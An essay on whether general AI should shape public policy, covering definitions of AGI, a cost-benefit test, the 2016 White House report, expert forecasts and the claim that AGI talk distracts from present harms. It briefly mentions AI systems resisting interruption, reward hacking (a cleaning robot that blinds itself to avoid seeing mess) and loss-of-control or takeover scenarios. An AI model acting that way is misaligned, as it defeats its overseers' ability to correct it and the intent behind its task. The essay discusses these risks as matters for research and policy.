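# Is General AI Relevant to Public Policy? The Distraction Claim and the Distinction between Narrow and General Intelligence

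## Narrow AI, general AI and what makes a possibility relevant to policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Until recently, nearly every AI system in practical use did one kind of work, such as playing a game, recommending products or recognising faces. Since the field began in the 1950s, some researchers have pursued a machine that could handle any problem a person can think through. Governments now have to decide whether the possibility of such a machine should affect what they do today. Many officials, scholars and company executives say it should have little or no effect, because talk of general or sentient AI distracts from the harm that deployed systems already do, including wrongful arrests, biased decisions, fraud and loss of privacy. Many AI safety researchers reply that general AI could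 bring risks as grave as human extinction, and that some preparations have to come before the technology. People on both sides often use the same words in different senses.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system performs well only on the kind of task it was built or trained to do. The usual example is a chess program. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not play draughts or translate a letter. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a paper on the strengths and weaknesses of language models, gives a practical sign that a system is narrow: after even a small change in the context or specification, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did.

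General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. This is roughly the definition in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the White House's National Science and Technology Council. Some definitions set a lower bar, such as the one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), which requires a system to reach the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that matched an ordinary adult at nine tasks in ten and failed badly at the tenth would meet the DeepMind definition but not the stricter one.

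Current language models sit in that gap, and people disagree about whether they are general. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and acquires many other abilities in the process. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also summarised Astra's known results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's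 organisers caution that a top score is not proof of AGI. OpenAI's own figures for Astra range from 41.4 per cent on a benchmark called AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

People who have worked on the question for decades interpret such results differently. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that language models were general from the start because there is no fixed list of tasks one can give them. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

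Officials often avoid the dispute by speaking of general-purpose AI, a term for existing models that can serve many uses, which does not imply human-level ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these models' abilities as "jagged" because the same system can match experts on graduate-level science questions and fail at some basic tasks.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Nobody has built one, but Genewein and colleagues give a demanding hypothetical example. Their system would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. On their account, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one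 domain.

### Generality, skill, autonomy and sentience

Arguments about general AI often conflate four properties, though a system can have some of them without the others. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do. Skill is how well it does each of them. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction, and sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Specialists commonly conflate these properties too. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some researchers consider self-awareness necessary for AGI.

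Skill and generality are the easiest to separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, in Musser's comparison, were barely articulate but general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare autonomy more systematically in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, where they rate four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. On their generality scale, 1 means a single task, 2 a family of closely related tasks, 3 several different domains and 5 everything a human mind can do. On their autonomy scale, a system at 2 needs a person who stays engaged throughout, a system at 3 works mostly alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and a system at 4 needs no help in certain circumstances.

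| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a web browser | 3 | 3 |

Two researchers assigned these scores by judgment rather than measurement, and all four systems are now old. Still, the contrast between the car and ChatGPT-3.5 is hard to dispute. The chatbot could advise, translate and write code, but a person had to start every task and check the result. The car can only drive, but it does so in traffic without a human driver. A law aimed at machines that act unsupervised would cover the car but not the chatbot, while a law aimed at machines with a broad range of abilities would cover only the chatbot.

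Developers can also largely choose how autonomous a system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a highly capable system stop at intervals to ask its user for guidance, or let a weak one run by itself on simple jobs. Some writers nonetheless build autonomy into the meaning of AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building such systems, defines AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A machine that could do any intellectual job but only ever answered questions would not be AGI in that sense, though it would be general AI under the stricter definition above, which does not mention autonomy.

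Sentience is harder to place in the distinction between narrow and general AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates sentience with experiences such as pleasure and suffering, and notes that abilities like spatial navigation and monitoring one's own thinking could in principle exist without such experiences. Everyday judgments also separate sentience from intellectual ability. Most people believe that a mouse can suffer, although it cannot do most human intellectual tasks, and few believe that a chess program suffers when it loses.

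It is less clear whether intelligence and consciousness would remain separate in general AI. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, raises the possibility that the organisation a system needs for rich experience overlaps closely with the organisation it needs for flexible intelligence, or is the same. It also reports an opposing suggestion by a researcher named Seth that similar problems may produce similar abilities in two kinds of system, only one of which is conscious. The evidence does not show which view is right, so a claim that general AI will or will not be sentient needs its own argument.

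### The test of policy relevance

A possibility is relevant to policy if taking it seriously changes what a government should do now. It is not relevant if the best plan for a government that ignores it is the same as the best plan for a government that gives it the weight the evidence supports. Plans include research, monitoring and hiring experts, so a possibility can be relevant even if the only change it justifies is better measurement.

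A possibility's relevance to policy depends only partly on how likely it is. Suppose a city is building a school in a region with occasional earthquakes, and engineers put the chance of a severe one during the building's life at 1 per cent. Such an earthquake would do $500 million of damage, counting lives as well as property. A stronger frame would add $2 million to the cost of construction and prevent half of the damage. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, which is more than the extra $2 million. The city should pay for the stronger frame, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody will ever need it.

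In general terms, take a measure that costs *c* and prevents a share *r* of a loss *L*, where the loss has probability *p*. On this simple reckoning the measure is worth its price when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

If the earthquake were half as likely, the expected saving would drop to $1.25 million and the frame would no longer be worth buying. If builders could add the frame just as cheaply after a reliable warning, the city could wait to decide. But earthquakes give little warning and strengthening a finished building costs far more, so the city has to decide now.

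A possibility can likewise be relevant to policy even if it is far off. A government choosing a site for nuclear waste has to consider groundwater thousands of years from now, because it is choosing the site this decade and will not easily move the waste afterwards. An event that is certain to happen may still be irrelevant. Influenza will return next winter, but a health ministry that has already ordered its vaccines does not need to change its plans because of that. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, but there is nothing useful a government can do about it.

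Two people can therefore agree on when general AI will arrive and still disagree about its relevance to policy, because they disagree about *r*, the good that early action would do. Someone who expects it within five years may believe that no measure available today would help, while someone who expects it in forty may think that certain institutions take that long to build.

The formula has an obvious weakness when *L* is very large. If the loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability can outweigh every other concern, and many people take that as a reason to distrust the calculation rather than act on it. Nobody knows *p* or *r* with any precision for general AI, either. The formula does show which quantity a given disagreement is about.

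The test also applies separately to general AI and to other dangerous AI. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, published by the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon. The expert would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, and that model might be mediocre at everything else. A government could therefore conclude that general AI is irrelevant to its plans and still have urgent work to do on catastrophic risks.

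### The forms that the dismissal takes

Those who say that general AI should not concern governments give at least four different reasons:

- General AI is too distant, or too unlikely, for governments to plan around it now.
- General AI would call for the same policies as the AI that already exists, so a government need not decide whether it is coming.
- Talk of general AI crowds out present harms, because it draws attention, money and expertise away from them.
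- The idea of general AI is confused, so it does not describe a definite possibility that a government could take seriously.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the rest, and they bear on the test in different ways. The claim about sameness of policy, if true, settles the matter. The claim that general AI is distant does not, as the nuclear waste example shows, unless waiting would also do little harm. The claim about crowding out is about what gets neglected when people discuss general AI, and it could be true even if general AI were highly relevant to policy. In that case a government would have two real problems and too few people to work on them. If the idea of general AI is confused, the test cannot be applied to it, though Transformer warns that vagueness about AGI also gives people an easy excuse to dismiss dangers that do not depend on AGI.

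Some combinations are inconsistent. A person cannot consistently say both that general AI is decades away and that the idea is confused, because the first claim requires some notion of what its arrival would look like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that a developer would have to reproduce.

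The claim that general AI needs no new policies is in similar tension with the claim that attention to it crowds out attention to present harms. If the same measures address both general AI and present harms, officials who worry about general AI should end up supporting measures that also help people whom AI is harming today. Their worry can do damage only if it leads them to support different measures, or to make speeches without supporting any.

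The claim about distance depends most on what existing systems can do, and that is changing quickly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its newest models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the testing organisation METR, found fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

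## The view that general AI is too far off to shape policy

The Obama White House made the fullest official case for leaving general AI out of current policy in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, wrote the report after five public workshops and 161 written responses to a request for comments. Its passage on general AI is about a page long and makes an argument in several steps, not all of which depend on one another.

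### The argument of the 2016 White House report

The Council saw remarkable progress in narrow AI, but it also saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI that decades of attempts had done little to close. In a footnote, it explained that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, and that each application seemed to need its own methods. A team that had written a good translation program still had nearly everything to learn about making a car drive itself, so nobody could extend a narrow solution into a general one.

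The Council then agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. Another footnote notes that people in the field had often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The footnote also warns against assuming that a machine that does one hard thing well must be close to doing everything.

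The Council did consider superintelligence. It described the idea that AI systems might design better AI systems, which would design still better ones, until people lost control of their future or died out. It thought such an intelligence explosion was far from certain, and found it also plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

The last premise is about policy. The Council held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were right. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund some longer-term research. It concluded that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

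If that premise about policies is true, the conclusion follows no matter when general AI arrives. The premise is easier to believe if general AI is far off, because it is hard to think of a useful rule for a machine that nobody will build for thirty years. Anyone who comes to doubt that general AI is that far off therefore has a reason to re-examine the premise.

Although the Council thought general AI should have "little impact" on policy, it told its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on progress, especially on milestones that might show general AI approaching. It wanted the government to watch for the same milestones abroad, and companies to tell officials when one was likely to be reached soon. It also asked for more basic and long-term research, at a time when the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI work. In effect, the Council was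 treating general AI as slightly relevant to policy. Academics and companies then published most basic research openly, but the Council foresaw that monitoring would become harder if competition made the companies secretive.

### Support from the public comments and from Obama

Several professional bodies took a similar view in their comments to the White House. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reprints extracts. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US scientific society for AI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He blamed successes such as AlphaGo for a "false perception" that machines had general, human-level abilities. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group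 of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He worried about both exaggerated pessimism and exaggerated hope, because people who overrate AI use it carelessly and may later turn against the research.

Smith's comment was less dismissive than that makes it sound. Smith also called for a discipline of AI safety engineering and asked the government to consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could keep control of them.

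Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, went further than either society. In the absence of any quantifiable risk from a runaway AI, Hagemann argued, officials should not talk as if the danger were known, and "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs. The advice about language is reasonable. But the lack of a number is not evidence that the number is small, and an official who has no idea how likely something is cannot settle the matter by treating it as zero. (The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed rogue AI too, on the different ground that such fears assume machines can become sentient.)

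President Obama gave the most relaxed version of this view in an interview with *Wired*. He said that general AI was "still a reasonably long way away" and that he had told the national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it made sense, as a precaution, to consider benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it came in three decades or five, he said, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

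Both Obama and the Council were relying on a clear warning while there was still time to act, but a forecast that general AI is far off does not guarantee one.

### The replies in 2016

Although MIRI had warned about superintelligence for years, it called the White House report "very promising" and found its recommendations on AGI reasonable. MIRI's own submission helps explain this response. In it, Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that the danger was a machine that pursues its programmed goals all too well when those goals differ from what its designers intended, rather than one that wakes up and rebels, as in films. He wanted technical research on safety and control, and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. He advised against broad regulation, given how uncertain experts were and how much good AI could do in the near future.

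So in 2016, an institute that feared general AI and an administration that thought it was decades away asked for much the same things. This is some evidence for the Council's premise about policy, at least at the time.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had started much of the argument, offered the White House four research problems that people could begin on at once:

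- how to make a learning system behave well when human feedback is rare or absent
- how to keep a system from resisting interruption
- how to stop it from meeting the letter of its objective in destructive ways, a failure that researchers call reward hacking
- how to infer what people want when they do not act with perfect rationality

None of these requires general AI. The Council itself quoted the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.

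Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less satisfied. The White House report mentions that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, compared it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public. Hibbard thought the underestimate had led to weak recommendations, and proposed that the public have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system and that the government look for powerful systems as it looks for nuclear and biological weapons. The Council had chosen different policies, so Hibbard was disputing its claim about policy as well as its date. However, Hibbard's main argument for such a large impact was that the mind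 has a physical basis and technology will therefore match it eventually, which doesn't indicate when that will happen.

People disagreed more sharply about when general AI would arrive and what followed from the answer. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives its wording and results. The AAAI had sent 193 of its fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni regarded anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon, which covered 74 of the 80 answers.

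Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey proved nothing about danger because it had not asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. The argument in Bostrom's book did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and Bostrom thought the usual surveys gave too little weight to late dates. In Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of the 29 who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, governments should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

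Dafoe and Russell had a historical example too. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Experts have made large errors in both directions, so neither Rutherford's misjudgement nor Simon's chess prediction shows whether sceptics or enthusiasts are usually wrong.

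Etzioni replied in November and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni still held that claims about AI risk had to be based on data, and left the remaining questions to be settled over time.

Dafoe and Russell seem to have been right on the main point. An answer of "more than 25 years" gives a person's best guess but not how unsure they are. A respondent who thought 2050 the most likely date might also have seen a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by 2035, and whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on that chance. But Dafoe and Russell did not show which precautions would have helped in 2016. Etzioni could have accepted their whole argument about Rutherford and still asked what the government should do.

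### What the forecasts support

The Council's own figures fit poorly with its forecast. It cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which 80 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI eventually, and half put the chance of it by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance by 2040 but less than 10 per cent by 2036 must assign more than 40 percentage points to the four years in between. The Council also reported that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

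The Council had good reasons to distrust all such numbers. One review it cited found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. Another examined 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most of them put general AI within the next 20 years. This record widens the range of possible dates at both ends, so it is not an argument for late dates.

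Later surveys reached more people. Müller and Bostrom had drawn part of their sample from conferences on AGI and the theory of AI. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 replies, which the blog Slate Star Codex described as a fairly good cross-section of mainstream opinion. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Even odds by |
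|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2057 |
| Repeat, 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| Repeat, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

The 2057 figure is the median answer to one phrasing of the question, while the figures from the two later surveys pool two phrasings. AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 survey, was surprised that the date was later than those in previous surveys, which ranged from 2035 to 2050, even though machine learning had made so much progress in the meantime. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead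 of every task, and their answer was 2116, almost 70 years later for nearly the same event. A government should probably not rely much on any of these dates.

Sceptics have since cited a 2025 survey by the AAAI. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) reported that 76 per cent of its 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and that 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Salvaggio considered the first figure good reason to doubt that AGI is near.

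But the question in the AAAI survey was about one method, scaling up, which means building the same kind of system with more data and computing power. A researcher can expect that to fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within ten years. Researchers told the Council in 2016 that there was "no clear path toward General AI". Eight months later a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Those models translate, write programs and answer medical questions without a separate method for each, which the Council had described as infeasible in its footnote on narrow AI. The survey is therefore decent evidence that more computing power alone won't produce AGI, but weak evidence about when AGI might arrive.

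The Forecasting Research Institute assembled a panel of computer scientists, economists and people in industry. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, the panel's members expected AI progress to be much slower than company leaders were promising.

The newest forecasts come from individuals and are much earlier. In a November 2026 debate reported in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. Earlier that month, Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's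 board. In Achiam and Jaffee's *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (2026), Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it.

Interviewers sought these people out for their strong views on the subject, and two of them hold positions at OpenAI, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Erdil's numbers are perhaps the most useful because they are the most cautious. His median date for full automation is 2040, the same year that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for a less demanding milestone. Yet that forecast is compatible with a one in five chance of machines that outdo every expert in little more than two years. A government that accepted even half that probability could no longer dismiss general AI as too distant. To justify inaction, it would have to argue that nothing it could do now would help.

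### Krishnan's claim that events had refuted imminent AGI

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, revived the argument from distance at the White House in a more confident form. After OpenAI released its model GPT-5 in August 2025, he posted that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he left at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy.

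Krishnan's claim about timing had some support, as researchers who take the risks of AGI very seriously were also pushing back their forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described AGI before 2029 as "substantially less likely" than before. Very fast progress had seemed possible for 2025, but the actual pace was probably only somewhat above the historical rate.

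"Proven wrong" was still too strong, because one release cannot refute a forecast about the next several years. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the post and a reply from a commentator called Prinz, who attributed the supposed refutation to OpenAI's choice of name. OpenAI had called a cheap, fast model GPT-5 when it also had a reasoning model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay also complains that people who declare imminent AGI disproved often mean only that it will not come within a very short time, and then make policy as if it were decades away.

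Krishnan's later interviews were mostly about other things. He ruled out formal licensing in an interview with the *Financial Times* on 3 July 2026. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*, referring to the US agency that approves new drugs. On 28 July, as a private citizen, he told the lawyer John Quinn on the podcast Law, disrupted that the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks" and that this was the wrong way to handle a race with China. He argued that licensing would bring months of delay and a large bureaucracy, an objection that doesn't depend on how far off general AI is.

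By then the administration had begun to intervene in the release of new models. Quinn noted that it had temporarily blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and asked whether this was a reversal. Krishnan said it was not, because the administration had always recognised the risks and simply wanted to see models with advanced hacking abilities a few days before hostile users did. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, however, reported that a growing number of federal agencies and officials had come to share safety concerns that the administration once dismissed. President Trump remained unmoved in public. In September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that self-improving models could become too hard to control, Hindustan Times' *Trump dismisses AI could 'kill us all' warning* (2026) reported the president's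 answer that the United States must stay ahead of China.

None of this shows whether general AI is near, because the administration acted on what the models could do to computer networks, and a system could have that ability without being general. But the episode is relevant to Obama's expectation that people would see general AI coming, and to the Council's request that companies give officials early notice of important advances. Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Krishnan recalled on Law, disrupted that the administration learned of the model perhaps a week or two before Anthropic announced the programme, and that the government later felt "caught by surprise".

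## The view that talk of general AI draws attention from present harms

Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction as well as a false prediction. In October 2016, in the same week that the White House published its report, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had argued in the journal *Nature* that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise the workshops behind the report and thought these had exposed a blind spot.

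### The claim from 2016 to 2026

Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that hospitals, courts and police forces were already using AI, but that there was no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always moved these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Finding an error like that requires knowing how the hospital admits patients. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to fund much more work of this kind, with lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists taking part.

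They thought hypothetical cases had come to dominate public debate instead. Rule by a superintelligent machine was the most discussed, but they complained just as much about the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five, which commentators had applied to driverless cars. They gave no measurement of how much attention either topic received.

The claim became sharper in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of executives and academics signed it. Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender replied in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, that the real threats were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft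 through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused company laboratories of publishing "junk science" that pointed regulators towards imaginary dangers. They fairly objected, for instance, that OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but would not let anyone see the data. Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the results in physics and mathematics that Anthropic reported in 2026.

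The editors of *Nature* took the same side in June 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the editorial's two complaints: that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. (The philosopher Huw Price and a colleague replied in *Nature and the machines* that the editors had not considered the cost of being wrong.)

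Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing errors in commercial face-analysis software, disputes the idea that AI's present harms are less serious than its possible future ones. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked her about superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Buolamwini answered that the "x-risk" she worried about was "being excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems. Her examples included autonomous weapons and people who die slowly because AI systems cut them off from health care or housing.

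The most official statement of this claim is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). After hearing 41 expert witnesses, the committee concluded that the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. These included harms such as fraud, disinformation, child abuse images and discrimination, as well as the economic opportunity that the committee feared Britain would miss.

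The committee still asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, and for warning signs of catastrophes that could kill more than 1,000 people in the UK. It thought existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely within ten. In a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that unintended AI behaviour could, at worst, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

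### How the talk could delay a remedy

The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) names three men whom American police falsely arrested because of AI: Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. In such cases, officers run a suspect's picture through software that compares it with a database of photographs, then arrest the person the software picks out. Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 over a shoplifting he did not commit.

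Suppose a legislator proposes a law that bars police from arresting anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, and from buying the software until an independent laboratory has tested how often it errs on faces of different skin colours. Critics have described at least four ways in which talk of general AI could delay such a law.

Talk of general AI could use up legislative time. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini warns that treating hypothetical dangers as more important than present harms diverts resources and legislators' attention. If a committee has room for one AI bill this year and spends its hearings on extinction, a bill on the use of AI in arrests waits until at least next year. This can happen only if the same people are responsible for both subjects. In the United States, cities and states make many of the rules for their own police, so a congressional hearing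 on superintelligence takes little time from that work. The effect should be larger in a country where one legislature handles both subjects.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) adds that present harms look trivial next to the end of humanity. A legislator who ranks problems by their worst possible outcome will always put a false arrest below human extinction, even with enough time to address both.

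Funding could have a similar effect. The law on arrests depends on a test, and somebody has to design it, collect the photographs and find out how the software performs in poor light. If funders pay for work on controlling superintelligence instead, the legislator may have no reliable test to write into the law. Crawford and Calo worried about this kind of gap. However, a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might never have paid for audits of police software, in which case the audits have lost no funding.

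The choice of experts is perhaps the easiest of the four to believe, because a hearing or a summit has limited seats. If the subject is what models may do in 2030, officials will invite people who build models. Defence lawyers, police officers and people like Parks know more about how a bad match leads to an arrest, but they have little to contribute on future models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI makes technical people the default experts in fields where they have no experience, such as nursing. It pointed to parents who had to fight for a say over facial recognition in classrooms. The Lords committee similarly worried that officials without technical knowledge come to rely on a small pool of people from industry.

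Finally, legislators could write rules that apply only to future models, such as a law that takes effect only when a model passes some threshold of computing power or general ability. A face-matching program does one job and needs fairly little computing power, so it would never reach the threshold. The government could announce that it had regulated AI while the police kept using face matching as before. Hanna and Bender had a similar complaint about the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they thought hinted at an apocalypse and did nothing about existing damage. Still, a law on future models would harm people in Parks's position only if legislators accepted it as a substitute for the law on arrests.

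### The charge that the talk serves AI companies

Many people who make this claim think that the distraction is useful to somebody. Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy to the British prime minister Tony Blair, thinks it is deliberate. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) writes that he believes every leading figure in AI recognises a contradiction. They have to say that AI will transform the world in order to raise capital, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right people to guide it. Mulgan describes seven moves for escaping this contradiction: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. Amplifying means issuing a vague statement about existential risk every few years, which fills the media and diverts journalists from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Feinting means calling for regulation in public while lobbying against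 it in private.

Mulgan complains that the world has talked about AI's profound effects but done very little to govern it. He does not think AI is overrated, and many people who fear general AI would make the same complaint. Yet he counts some of the institutions they favour among the distractions. He calls the testing of models by Britain's AI Security Institute important, but thinks it covers only a tiny fraction of the risks and that such bodies attract bright people who might otherwise be writing enforceable rules.

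The AI Now Institute is more concerned with investment. It argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into data centres, because no one can weigh drawbacks against a benefit that has no limits. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. It also reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute thinks warnings of extinction also help AI companies by making flawed products sound all-powerful and encouraging governments to race against China.

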